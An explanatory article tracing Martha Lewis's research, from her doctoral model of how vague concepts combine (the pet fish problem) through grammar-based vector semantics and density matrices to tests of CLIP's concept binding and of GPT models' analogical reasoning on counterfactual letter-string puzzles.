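# Martha Lewis: from modelling concepts to testing analogy in AI

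## Doctoral research at Bristol: how vague concepts combine (2010–2015)

Martha Lewis is an assistant professor of neurosymbolic AI at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC). Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Lewis studies how people form new concepts from existing ones and whether AI systems can do the same.

The University of Oxford's profile page *Martha Lewis* gives the dates of the degrees below, and Lewis's *Research* gives the dates of the Bristol scholarship and the Amsterdam fellowship. The University of Bristol's *Dr Martha Lewis* gives the order of her posts up to the Bristol lectureship, and the University of Amsterdam's *Four UvA MacGillavry Fellows share their year* (2025) covers her current post.

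- 2003: BA in mathematics and philosophy, Balliol College, Oxford
- September 2010: MSc in evolutionary and adaptive systems, University of Sussex
- October 2010 to April 2015: doctoral research in complexity sciences, University of Bristol (MRes January 2012, PhD April 2015)
- By 2016: postdoctoral researcher in the Quantum Group, Department of Computer Science, University of Oxford
- August 2017 to July 2021: Veni postdoctoral fellowship, ILLC, Amsterdam
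- After the fellowship: lecturer in engineering mathematics, University of Bristol
- Since 2024: assistant professor of neurosymbolic AI, ILLC, Amsterdam

Lewis's Bristol thesis, *Modelling compositionality of vague concepts* (2015), asked how vague concepts combine, a question that Lewis's later work keeps returning to. Lewis and Jonathan Lawry published the thesis's central model in a journal article, *Hierarchical conceptual spaces for concept combination* (Lewis and Lawry, 2016). Lawry, a Bristol researcher, had developed the account of vagueness that Lewis built on.

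### Vague concepts and the pet fish problem

Many everyday concepts have no sharp boundary. Some people are clearly tall and others clearly are not, but nobody can name the exact height that separates them. Prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch supported with experiments in the 1970s, explains this by giving each concept a prototype, its most typical case, instead of a strict definition. Other things belong to the concept to the degree that they resemble the prototype.

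The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors represents similarity as closeness in a conceptual space, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness, height or weight. A property like "purple" is a region of the space of colours. Gärdenfors requires such regions to be convex, so anything lying between two purples is also purple. The centre of the region therefore always falls inside it and can serve as the prototype.

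All this describes single concepts, but it is harder to explain what happens when people combine two. Much work on language assumes compositionality, the property that the meaning of a whole follows from its parts and the way they are put together. Lewis and Lawry (2014), in *A Label Semantics Approach to Linguistic Hedges*, leave open whether compositionality fully explains meaning, but they consider it important because people create and understand combinations of words they have never met before.

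Fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, once looked like the natural way to do the calculation. It gives each thing a degree of membership in a concept, from 0 to 1, and the standard rule for "and" takes the smaller of the two degrees. In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith published a counterexample that became known as the pet fish problem, or the guppy effect. A goldfish is not a typical pet, since typical pets are furry and affectionate, nor is it a typical fish, but it is a very typical pet fish. The minimum rule cannot produce this result whatever the numbers, because the smaller of two numbers never exceeds either of them. Under the rule, a goldfish that scores 0.6 as a pet and 0.625 as a fish must score 0.6 as a pet fish.

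James Hampton, a psychologist whose experiments the thesis draws on throughout, argued that the rule fails because it uses only degrees of membership and ignores the attributes associated with a concept, such as having fur or living in water.

### What Hampton measured

Hampton's 1987 study, as Lewis and Lawry report it, had two parts. In the first, participants listed attributes for six pairs of concepts and for their combinations, for example "sports", "games", "sports which are games" and "games which are sports". In the second, participants rated how important each attribute was to each concept. Hampton later converted these ratings into numbers, with an attribute scoring 4 if it was necessarily true of every example and −2 if it was necessarily false of every example. "Replaces people", for instance, averaged 2.00 for machines and −1.00 for vehicles, which leaves open how important it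 should be for machines that are also vehicles.

A sum, with fixed weights, of an attribute's importance in each of the two concepts usually best predicted its importance in the combination. The combined concept also inherited the attributes of both its parts. But the rule had persistent exceptions. If people thought an attribute was necessary or impossible for one of the concepts, they thought the same for the combination, whatever the other concept contributed. The second noun in phrases like "sports which are games" also counted for more, and concepts with many attributes tended to dominate those with few.

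The hardest result to explain was emergence. "Lives in a cage" matters little to the concept of a pet or the concept of a bird, yet people rated it as important for pets that are birds. A formula that uses only the two low ratings cannot predict that this attribute will become important while others with equally low ratings will not. To account for Hampton's data, a theory therefore had to explain why the weighted sum works so often and say something useful about the cases where it fails.

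### Membership as a probability

Lewis's starting point was label semantics, Lawry's account of vagueness. In this account a word applies to a thing if the thing lies within a certain distance of the word's prototype, and speakers are unsure what that distance is. If *d*(*x*, *P*) is the distance between a thing *x* and the prototype *P* of a word *L*, and ε is the uncertain threshold, then the membership of *x* in *L* is

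μ_L(*x*) = Prob( *d*(*x*, *P*) ≤ ε ).

If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.3, a thing at the prototype has membership 1, a thing 0.15 away has membership 0.5, and a thing more than 0.3 away has membership 0. The formula gives the same kind of graded score as fuzzy set theory, but now the score has a meaning. It measures a speaker's uncertainty about how widely a word applies, which can remain even when the facts about the thing are clear.

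Thresholds were attractive partly because they allow both overlaps and gaps between concepts. Gärdenfors had divided a conceptual space completely among its prototypes, so that every point received exactly one label. Lewis and Lawry think the gaps are right. The first Western scientists to meet a duck-billed platypus, for example, had no category for it. Thresholds also give a simple treatment of hedges, words such as "very" and "quite" that tighten or loosen another word. "Very tall" keeps the prototype of "tall" and narrows the threshold, while "quite tall" widens it. Zadeh had modelled "very" by squaring the membership score. That has roughly the right effect, but Lewis and Lawry (2016) object in *The Utility of Hedged Assertions in the Emergence of Shared Categorical Labels* that it does not correspond to anything speakers might be doing.

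### A second space for combinations

Hampton's attributes do not fit easily into a conceptual space of the ordinary kind. They are mostly yes-or-no matters, and something like "has feathers" is complicated in itself, quite unlike height or hue. The model therefore works on two levels. At the lower level each attribute is a label in a space of its own, where the threshold rule gives the probability that a thing has it. At the upper level each attribute becomes a single yes/no dimension, so that a thing is a string of ones and zeros. The prototype of the combined concept is one such string, and each dimension has a weight λ that reflects its importance. The distance between two strings *x* and *y* is the total weight of the attributes on which they differ:

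H(*x*, *y*) = λ₁|*x*₁ − *y*₁| + … + λₙ|*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ|.

(Definition 1 of the 2016 article misprints this, so that attributes on which the strings agree add to the distance. The thesis outline published in 2013 gives the correct version.) A penguin differs from the prototype of a bird on "flies", but that attribute has a small weight, so the penguin is still close enough to the prototype to count as a bird.

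The upper space now gets an uncertain threshold of its own, and the weighted sum follows from a particular choice of it. Let λ_T be the sum of all the weights, and let the threshold be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and λ_T. A thing that lacks attributes with a total weight of *m* lies at distance *m* from the prototype. The chance that the threshold exceeds *m* is 1 − *m*/λ_T, which is just the share of the total weight belonging to the attributes the thing does have. Averaging over the uncertainty about each attribute gives

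μ(*Y*) = Σ (λᵢ/λ_T) μᵢ(*Y*ᵢ),

where μᵢ(*Y*ᵢ) is the thing's membership in attribute *i*. Gärdenfors and Zadeh had both proposed that concepts are weighted sums of properties. Here the sum comes out as a theorem about uncertain thresholds.

Applying the same step again combines two concepts that are themselves combinations. In the paper's example, "success" consists of being rich (weight 0.75) and healthy (0.25), and "happy" consists of being healthy and busy (0.5 each). Combining the two equally gives a concept in which rich and healthy each weigh 0.375 and busy weighs 0.25. The result keeps the attributes of both parts and averages their weights, as Hampton found. However, the proof requires that the two prototypes not contradict each other on any attribute.

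Explaining Hampton's exceptions requires other thresholds. If an attribute has an importance of 0.9 in one concept and 0.6 in the other, and the second concept has four times the weight of the first, the weighted sum is 0.66. Restricting the threshold to the lower half of the possible distances raises the result to 0.744, closer to the high value that Hampton's participants tended to preserve. With equal weights and the same restriction, an attribute that is fully necessary to either concept remains fully necessary to the combination.

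The model handles emergence less well. A narrow threshold can raise an attribute's importance above its level in either concept, but only slightly if both levels are low. Under the paper's formula, an attribute with an importance of 0.1 in each concept can reach 0.19 at most. That is far below the importance of "lives in a cage", and any other attribute with the same two scores would rise by the same amount. Lewis and Lawry claim only that the model covers emergence "to some extent", and they acknowledge that it does not explain how some attributes gain importance while others lose it in the same combination. The model accommodates word order and dominance through weights chosen to fit them, but it does not explain these effects.

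The better empirical support comes from the thesis, which applied the model to Hampton's ratings of items such as penguins, dogs and cockatoos as birds, as pets and as birds that are pets. Hampton's regression used four fitted numbers for each combination. Lewis's model used two, the relative weight of the concepts and the range of the threshold, and fitted about as well on a statistical measure that penalises extra parameters. This is a fair test of the rule for combining memberships, but not of the underlying model of attributes, because each item's memberships in the two original concepts were taken directly from participants' ratings.

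### The goldfish worked through

In the 2016 article "pet" has two attributes, living in a house (weight 0.6) and being furry (0.4), and "fish" has two more, living in water and being scaly (0.5 each). A goldfish lives in a house and in water, is not furry, and counts as scaly to degree 0.25. The weighted sums are

- as a pet: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- as a fish: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

An equal average of these is 0.6125. That beats the minimum rule but still leaves the goldfish a better fish than pet fish, and no other weighting would help, since an average cannot exceed both of the numbers that go into it. So Lewis and Lawry let the threshold for "pet fish" range from 0 to 1.25, when the greatest possible distance is 1. A thing that counts as both pet and fish then scores 1, a thing that counts as only one of them scores 0.6, and a thing that is neither scores 0.2. For the goldfish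 the probabilities of those three cases are 0.375, 0.475 and 0.15, which gives

0.375 × 1 + 0.475 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.69.

The goldfish is now a better pet fish than it is a pet or a fish. The table compares this with the results from the two simpler rules and includes the other cases that Lewis and Lawry discuss.

| | As a pet | As a fish | Pet fish: minimum | Pet fish: equal average | Pet fish: 2016 model |
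|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Cod | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Furry, scaly animal living in a house and in water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The article acknowledges three weaknesses. The result depends on the chosen weights. If living in a house counts for 0.75 of being a pet instead of 0.6, the goldfish scores 0.75 both as a pet and as a pet fish, and the effect disappears. A tree scores 0.2 when it should score 0. The model's ideal pet fish is both furry and scaly, because the model cannot represent that fur and scales tend to exclude each other.

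The tree's score is more than a minor flaw, because with this threshold every score in the last column equals 0.2 plus four fifths of the equal average. The goldfish's success therefore depends on the same 0.2 that lets the tree in. Lewis and Lawry suggest choosing a threshold that never reaches as far as the tree, either by building one piece by piece or by using a standard curve such as the Beta(2, 1) distribution. If the piecewise version still gives 0.6 to a thing that is only a pet or only a fish, and 0 to a thing that is neither, the goldfish beats the cat by 0.66 to 0.6. The Beta curve fails with these weights, giving the goldfish 0.73 and the cat 0.75. Even in the piecewise version, a cat at 0.6 is uncomfortably close to being a pet fish, and the old minimum rule does better on that point.

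Preserving necessary attributes required a threshold narrower than the full range of distances, while accounting for the goldfish example required a wider one. No uniform threshold does both for the same pair of concepts.

The conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983, is easier to model. Told about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, most people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which violates probability theory. In the article's example, Linda fits "bank teller" to degree 0.375 and "feminist" to degree 1, and averaging the two equally gives 0.6875 for "feminist bank teller". The plain weighted sum is enough here because the combination only has to score higher than one of its parts. Lewis and Lawry suggest that people are forming a new concept with a new prototype,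 and judging how well Linda fits it, more than they are miscalculating a probability.

The physicist Diederik Aerts and colleagues developed a rival approach that uses the mathematics of quantum theory and handles such cases by letting context change a concept. Lewis and Lawry accept that this approach succeeds, but argue that theirs is conceptually simpler. Lewis nonetheless went on to use quantum-inspired models of meaning at Oxford.

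### Where the weights come from

The model depends heavily on the weights, so it needs some account of how speakers come to share them. Lewis and Lawry (2013) approached this by simulating artificial speakers, or agents, in *Concept Generation in Language Evolution*, a two-page outline of the thesis. Ten agents share two labels, each covering a scale from 0 to 1, but start with random weights for how much each label matters. A speaker and a listener look at the same object. The speaker picks whichever of four descriptions fits best: both labels, the first but not the second, the second but not the first, or neither. The speaker's reliability is a number *w* between 0 and 1. If the description's fit with the listener's own concepts is below *w*, the listener moves its weight a thousandth of the way towards the value that would make the fit equal to *w*.

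Lewis and Lawry averaged 25 runs for each setting and measured how far apart the agents' weights remained after 2,000 time steps. The agents came to agree only when reliability was above 0.5. This threshold follows from the set-up and isn't a finding about trust. The best of the four descriptions always fits to a degree of at least 0.5, for the listener as well as the speaker, so a listener who gives speakers a reliability of 0.5 or less never has reason to change anything. A fuller account, first presented in 2014, supports this explanation. In *Emerging Dimension Weights in a Conceptual Spaces Model of Concept Combination*, Lewis and Lawry (2016) also tried a rule under which listeners adjust whenever the fit differs from *w* in either direction, and the agents then agreed at low reliability too, though on different weights.

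When reliability is 1, each exchange between agents pushes the weight towards whichever label is more clear-cut for the object in view. The first label's weight settles, on average, at the proportion of objects for which that label is the clearer of the two. In one example, objects ranged from 0.25 to 0.75 on the first scale and from 0 to 0.5 on the second. Values near the middle of a scale are ambiguous, so the first label was clearer only a quarter of the time, and its weight settled at 0.25. When both labels were equally clear on average, the weight settled at 0.5. In this model, the importance of an attribute therefore reflects how well it sorts the objects that speakers meet. This is more satisfying than picking weights by hand to suit the goldfish, although nobody has derived the goldfish's weights in this way.

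The agents had to agree on only one number because they shared their labels from the start. In the companion simulation with hedges, they also had to agree on the prototypes and thresholds of their words. Letting them say "very" made different agents' categories more similar in the end, and letting them say "quite" reduced the overlap between each agent's own categories. Both hedges improved the categories but slowed the development of the shared language.

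## Oxford, Amsterdam and Bristol: meaning built from grammar and vectors (2014–2023)

Lewis moved from Bristol to Oxford's Quantum Group to work with Bob Coecke, who applied mathematics from quantum theory to language. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the project, which Lewis lists as "Algorithmic and Logical Aspects of Meaning". The Oxford framework uses grammar to combine concepts. Lewis's doctoral model had combined them without grammar, so it could tell a pet fish from a fishy pet only if someone adjusted the weights.

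Lewis took this work to the ILLC in 2017 on a Veni fellowship, a Dutch research grant that Lewis records as worth €250,000. The fellowship was titled "Metaphorical Meanings for Artificial Agents".

### How grammar combines word vectors

In *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (2010), Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark set out to combine two approaches to meaning. The first, distributional semantics, represents a word by the words that appear near it. If "dog" appears near "eat" 6 times in a text, near "sleep" 5 times and near "run" 7 times, its vector is (6, 5, 7). Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, but the method doesn't explain how to combine word vectors into the meaning of a sentence. The second, formal semantics, builds sentence meanings using grammatical rules but has no measure of how similar two meanings are.

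The combined method has three steps:

1. Give each word a grammatical type. A noun has type *n* and a sentence has type *s*. A transitive verb has type *n*ʳ *s* *n*ˡ, which means that it needs a noun on each side and then yields a sentence.
2. Cancel the types. "John likes Mary" has the type *n* (*n*ʳ *s* *n*ˡ) *n*. Each *n* cancels against the neighbouring *n*ʳ or *n*ˡ, and only *s* remains, so the sentence is grammatical.
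3. Do the matching calculation on the meanings. Nouns are vectors, and a transitive verb is a three-way table of numbers, indexed by subject, sentence and object. Each cancellation means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

An adjective takes one noun and yields another, so it is a matrix. Step 3 can follow step 2 because vector spaces and this kind of grammar, which Joachim Lambek devised, have the same abstract structure, called a compact closed category.

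A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that nouns have two dimensions, "hunter" and "prey", with dog = (0.8, 0.2) and cat = (0.3, 0.7). Let the sentence space have one dimension, from 0 for false to 1 for true. "Chase" is then a table of four numbers: 0.5 for hunter chasing hunter, 0.9 for hunter chasing prey, 0.1 for prey chasing hunter and 0.5 for prey chasing prey. The two possible sentences come out as

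- dogs chase cats: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.70
- cats chase dogs: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30

Simply adding the three words' vectors would give both sentences the same meaning.

All sentences end up in the same space whatever their structure, so any two can be compared. An earlier proposal by Stephen Clark and Stephen Pulman allowed comparisons only between sentences with the same structure. The drawback is that verb tables are very large. If noun and sentence vectors each have 300 dimensions, a single transitive verb needs 27 million numbers. Coecke and colleagues left implementation for later, and other researchers then found ways to build the tables from ordinary word vectors.

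### "Pet" as an adjective

Coecke and Lewis (2015), in *A Compositional Explanation of the 'Pet Fish' Phenomenon*, apply the framework to the phrase "pet fish", using the goldfish as their example. Fuzzy set theory treats "pet" and "fish" as two nouns and looks for their overlap. Coecke and Lewis point out that "pet" is an adjective here, so it should act on the noun. They build the adjective by adding the vectors of typical pets, here a dog, a cat and a goldfish, and apply it to "fish" by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry.

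| Attribute | "Pet" as adjective | "Fish" | "Pet fish" | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cared for | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Vicious | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Fluffy | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lives in the sea | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives in a house | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

(The paper prints the adjective with only five entries, but its results match the six shown here.)

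Typicality is the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. The goldfish scores 0.73 as a pet, 0.60 as a fish and 0.94 as a pet fish. The dog, the shark and the cat all score between 0.55 and 0.62 as pet fish, whereas in the doctoral model the cat scored close to the goldfish. The combined concept also loses the attribute of fur, because fish have none.

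The weights are again invented, and the result depends on which pets go into the adjective. If the sum contains only the dog and the cat, the goldfish's score as a pet fish falls to 0.60 and the cat overtakes it with 0.71. For the goldfish to score higher, the adjective must include some trace of scaly pets. This is reasonable, since people who know the word "pet" have usually heard of goldfish, but it means that part of the answer is already built into the adjective.

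Multiplication also conflicts with Hampton's finding that people keep necessary attributes, because an attribute that is necessary for pets vanishes if "fish" gives it a weight of zero. Coecke and Lewis therefore tried a second version based on the phrases Hampton had used, such as "pet which is a fish". In this version the verb "to be" is a matrix that records how far attributes go together. The grammar applies this matrix to the second noun before the multiplication, so word order now affects the scores. The goldfish scores 0.90 as a "pet which is a fish" and 0.89 as a "fish which is a pet", while the cat scores 0.78 and 0.65.

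With a suitable matrix for "to be", this version reproduces Hampton's attribute ratings almost perfectly, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9996, compared with 0.967 to 0.997 for Hampton's regression. However, for *k* attributes the matrix has *k*² adjustable numbers and only 2*k* ratings to fit, and Coecke and Lewis say the fit has no statistical significance. They leave open whether such matrices would explain emergent attributes.

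The paper's more lasting contribution was its argument that human concepts can be compositional even when people's ratings break the rules of classical probability. Diederik Aerts and others had taken the pet fish ratings as evidence that concepts are not compositional. Coecke and Lewis replied that classical probability is the wrong test, and that the meaning of "pet fish" does follow from its parts and how they are combined once grammar is part of the calculation.

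### Degrees of entailment

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot express that every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog. To deal with this, *Graded Entailment for Compositional Distributional Semantics* (Bankova, Coecke, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) replaced vectors with density matrices, which can represent a word as a weighted mixture of its instances. For example, "pet" might be 0.9 parts cat and 0.1 parts tarantula.

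They say that *A* entails *B* to degree *k* if *B* − *kA* is still a positive matrix. A matrix *M* is positive, in this sense, if *x*ᵀ*Mx* is never negative for any vector *x*. When all the entries off the diagonal are zero, this just means that no entry on the diagonal is negative. Write diag(*a*, *b*) for such a matrix, with the first place for dogs and the second for cats. If "dog" is diag(1, 0) and "pet" is an equal mixture, diag(0.5, 0.5), then

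pet − *k* · dog = diag(0.5 − *k*, 0.5),

which stays positive up to *k* = 0.5. In the other direction, dog − *k* · pet = diag(1 − 0.5*k*, −0.5*k*) has a negative entry for every *k* above zero, so "pet" does not entail "dog" to any degree.

The degree of entailment carries over to sentences. Suppose that "eat" is half "nibble" and half "scoff", and "sweets" is half "cake" and half "chocolate". "John eats sweets" then expands into four sentences, each with a weight of one quarter, including "John scoffs cake". So "John scoffs cake" entails "John eats sweets" to a degree of at least ½ × ½ = ¼. Bankova and colleagues prove in general that if two sentences have the same structure, the product of the word-by-word degrees is a lower bound for the degree between the sentences. The proof works because each *B* equals *kA* plus a positive remainder, and the grammatical operations keep positive matrices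 positive.

The rule excludes negation and words like "all". "Some dogs bark" entails "some pets bark" if the dogs are pets, but "all dogs bark" does not entail "all pets bark". The rule also does not cover pairs of sentences with different structures.

The meaning of *k* is less clear. Bankova and colleagues introduce it by saying that "dog" only partly entails "pet" because some dogs are working dogs. But the 0.5 in the example is the share of pets that are dogs, not the share of dogs that are pets. If working dogs had a dimension of their own that "pet" lacked, *k* would be zero, however many dogs were pets. The paper describes a more general error term that can handle such cases. The value of *k* also depends on how the matrices are scaled. If the diagonal adds up to 1, as is usual, no word can fully entail a different word. If the largest entry is 1 instead, "pet" becomes diag(1, 1)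 and "dog" entails it completely. Bankova and colleagues prefer the second convention in principle but leave the choice to experiments. Lewis's *Compositional Hyponymy with Positive Operators* (2019) later tested a related ordering on standard data sets for words and sentences, and its results were competitive with those of other methods.

The framework can also take meanings from conceptual spaces instead of vectors or density matrices. *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I* (Bolt, Coecke and colleagues, including Lewis, 2017) keeps the grammar but represents nouns as convex regions, and adjectives and verbs as relations between regions. "Banana" is a region of colours, tastes and textures, and "yellow" narrows only its colours. "Soft" sets a different limit for bananas than for apples. The sentence "beer tastes sweet" comes out as negative and surprising because the definition of "taste" lists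 that outcome in advance. Earlier work on conceptual spaces, including Lewis's doctoral model, had combined only nouns with nouns.

### A test on ambiguous verbs

Most of these examples were small and hand-made. Meyer and Lewis (2020), in *Modelling Lexical Ambiguity with Density Matrices*, learned the matrices from text. Here, each matrix represents an ambiguous word as a mixture of its meanings. If "bright" means "shiny" twice as often as it means "clever", its matrix is two thirds "shiny" and one third "clever". Combining it with another word should then pick out the right meaning.

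Their most successful method, multi-sense Word2DM, extends Word2Vec, a technique for learning word vectors. It keeps a separate vector for each sense of a word. Each time the word occurs in the training text, the method finds the sense closest to the surrounding words and updates only that one. The training text contained 2.8 billion words. Each word's matrix was 17 by 17, or 289 numbers, to keep it about the same size as the 300-number vectors it was compared with.

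The four test sets contain pairs of short phrases that differ in one verb. In "local family run small hotel", "operate" is a good replacement for "run" and "move" is a bad one, although "run" can mean either. People had rated how similar the phrases in each pair were, and Meyer and Lewis compared the models' ratings with these human ratings by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The existing models included GloVe, a set of word vectors, and BERT, a neural language model that Google released in 2018.

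| Test set | Pairs | Best existing model | Best density-matrix model | Five senses, chosen by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2008 | 120 | 0.397 (GloVe) | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| GS2011 | 200 | 0.304 (GloVe) | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| GS2012 | 194 | 0.471 (BERT) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| KS2013 | 194 | 0.314 (BERT) | 0.345 | 0.309 |

Meyer and Lewis report that their method beat every existing model on three of the four sets, using the best of several variants for each set. The single variant in the last column beat them on two. All the density-matrix scores in the table come from combining words with Phaser, which multiplies one word's matrix on both sides by the square root of the other's.

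They also measured ambiguity directly, using von Neumann entropy, which is higher when a matrix spreads more evenly over different senses. The entropy was 1.491 for "run" and 0.144 for "The family run the hotel". Phaser reduced the average entropy on all four sets. But it did the same for a simpler kind of density matrix whose similarity ratings had almost no correlation with people's, so lower entropy does not mean that the model has chosen the right sense. *Density Matrices for Metaphor Understanding* (2024) reports that metaphor, the subject of the Veni grant, was harder for density matrices than other kinds of ambiguity.

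### Testing image models at Bristol

By October 2020 Lewis was working at both Bristol and the ILLC, according to the addresses on the paper with Meyer. As a lecturer at Bristol, Lewis began testing whether large neural networks had the abilities that were built into the earlier models. The first major study, *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022), came out of a visit to Ellie Pavlick's group at Brown University and examined CLIP, a model that OpenAI had released in 2021.

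CLIP learned from 400 million images with captions. One part turns an image into a vector, another does the same for a caption, and CLIP picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. The study tested whether CLIP can bind concepts, that is, keep track of which colour belongs to which object. Given a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, a model that only listed colours and shapes would produce "red", "yellow", "cube" and "sphere", and could not rule out a yellow cube.

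The researchers generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours and offered five captions for each, only one of them correct. There were three tests:

- One object: the caption names its colour and shape.
- Two objects: the caption names one of them, and two of the wrong captions swap the colours or shapes in the picture, such as "red sphere" and "yellow cube".
- Relations: the caption gives the position of one object relative to another, such as "cube behind cylinder", and the wrong captions include the same words in reverse order.

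They also trained several models of the kind Lewis had worked on, which build the caption's vector from its words and match it to CLIP's image vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on combinations that these models had not seen during training. Guessing would score 20%. The researchers also tested BLIP, another image-and-text model, for comparison.

| Model | One object | Two objects | Relations |
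|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP as released | 92.4 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with further training | 78.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Word vectors added together | 85.2 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| Grammar-based: adjectives and relations as matrices | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| BLIP-Large as released | 97.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 |

CLIP scored 31.4% with two objects. A model that recognised the colours and shapes but guessed how they go together would score about the same, since it would be choosing among three plausible captions out of five. When CLIP was wrong, it almost always had either the colour or the shape right. On relations it scored zero, which is worse than guessing. Its errors there split exactly in half between two wrong captions, which suggests that CLIP tended to choose one arrangement of the objects whatever the picture showed.

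The grammar-based model did worst of all, although it follows the 2010 framework most closely. With one object or two, it scored over 99% on the combinations it had trained on and almost zero on new ones. Its matrices contained 4.7 million adjustable numbers in these tests, compared with 8,448 for the model that added word vectors. It also had few examples to learn from. The training pictures showed red spheres and red cylinders but no red cubes, so training never adjusted the matrix for "red" to work with cubes.

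Lewis, Nayak and colleagues concluded that CLIP represents the visual world in a way poorly suited to composition, but noted that the result may not extend far because they used artificial shapes and tested mainly one model. Later work partly revised this conclusion. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh traced the problem to how CLIP matches images to captions. *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise reports that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors each contain recoverable information about which concepts form which object.

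Other designs have since done better on the same kind of test. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025), by Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues including Lewis, compared CLIP with ViLT, which processes the image and text together, and with a classifier based on an image generator. Both alternatives bound colours to shapes well, but all three models struggled with relations when the possible answers included familiar combinations as well as new ones. The abstract suggests that CLIP's difficulty may come from representing words like "left" and "right" too similarly.

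Newer models that answer questions about images still make binding errors in scenes with several objects. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026) trained such models to give the coordinates of each object as they processed it, much as people attend to one thing at a time. This eliminated binding errors on the new tasks the models were trained on and let them handle new combinations.

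## With Melanie Mitchell: testing whether language models reason by analogy (2022–2025)

While at Bristol, Lewis also began working with Melanie Mitchell to test large language models, the text-predicting networks behind ChatGPT. Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico who studies analogical reasoning. Lewis spoke at the institute in December 2022 and lists it as an affiliation on both their joint papers. According to *Study*, an institute news item about the research, Lewis is a former research fellow who went there to work with Mitchell.

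### Letter strings and the claim about GPT-3

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies in 1985 as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. A typical puzzle is "abcd changes to abce; what does ijkl change to?" Most people answer ijkm. Few choose ijke, though it is also defensible under the rule "replace the last letter with e". Hofstadter and Mitchell later built computer models of how people solve such puzzles.

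In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on puzzles of this kind, as well as on verbal analogies, grids of digits and short stories. GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) on most types of letter-string problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 appeared to have an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning one that nobody had trained it for. The ability was also zero-shot, meaning that GPT-3 didn't need solved examples of the task in the prompt.

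GPT-3 might instead have been completing familiar sequences without inferring the abstract rule. Its training text contained the alphabet many times, and probably some letter-string puzzles too.

### What changes when the alphabet changes

A counterfactual variant of a test can distinguish between these explanations. It keeps the test's abstract rule but changes a familiar assumption, in this case the order of the alphabet. A solver who understands the rule should do about as well as before, while one who relies on familiar sequences should do worse.

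One of the alphabets in Lewis and Mitchell's prompts swaps only *b* and *u*, so it begins "aucde" and ends "rstbvwxyz". Suppose "aucd" changes to "auce", and the question is what "qrst" changes to. The rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one. In this alphabet *b* follows *t*, so the answer is "qrsb". Someone using the ordinary alphabet would answer "qrsu".

In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) had already tested GPT-3 on shuffled alphabets and found that it did much worse than people. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made the test more systematic and added GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This conference paper covered only the simplest puzzles, in which the target is an ordinary run of letters or symbols. The 136 human participants averaged 75%, while GPT-3 scored 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%.

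Lewis and Mitchell also sorted a sample of the wrong answers. About 39% of people's errors followed some other valid rule, like the one that gives ijke, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The models made mistakes that people rarely made, such as using the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt.

### The full study: letter strings

The journal paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), extended the tests to harder letter strings, digit grids and stories. Its preprint (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) was titled *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, but the published version limits the claim to GPT models.

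For the letter strings, Lewis and Mitchell reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, with seven different alphabets at each level. They also made alphabets of non-letter symbols. The puzzles used six kinds of change:

- extending a sequence: abcd to abcde
- replacing the last letter with its successor: abcd to abce
- replacing the first letter with its predecessor: bcde to acde
- removing a repeated letter: abbcd to abcd
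- correcting a wrong letter: abcwe to abcde
- sorting: adcbe to abcde

In harder puzzles, the solver had to apply the change to a different kind of string. Webb and colleagues call this a generalisation. For example, if abcd changes to abce, then iijjkkll should change to iijjkkmm, and ikmo to ikmq. The hardest puzzles combined three generalisations.

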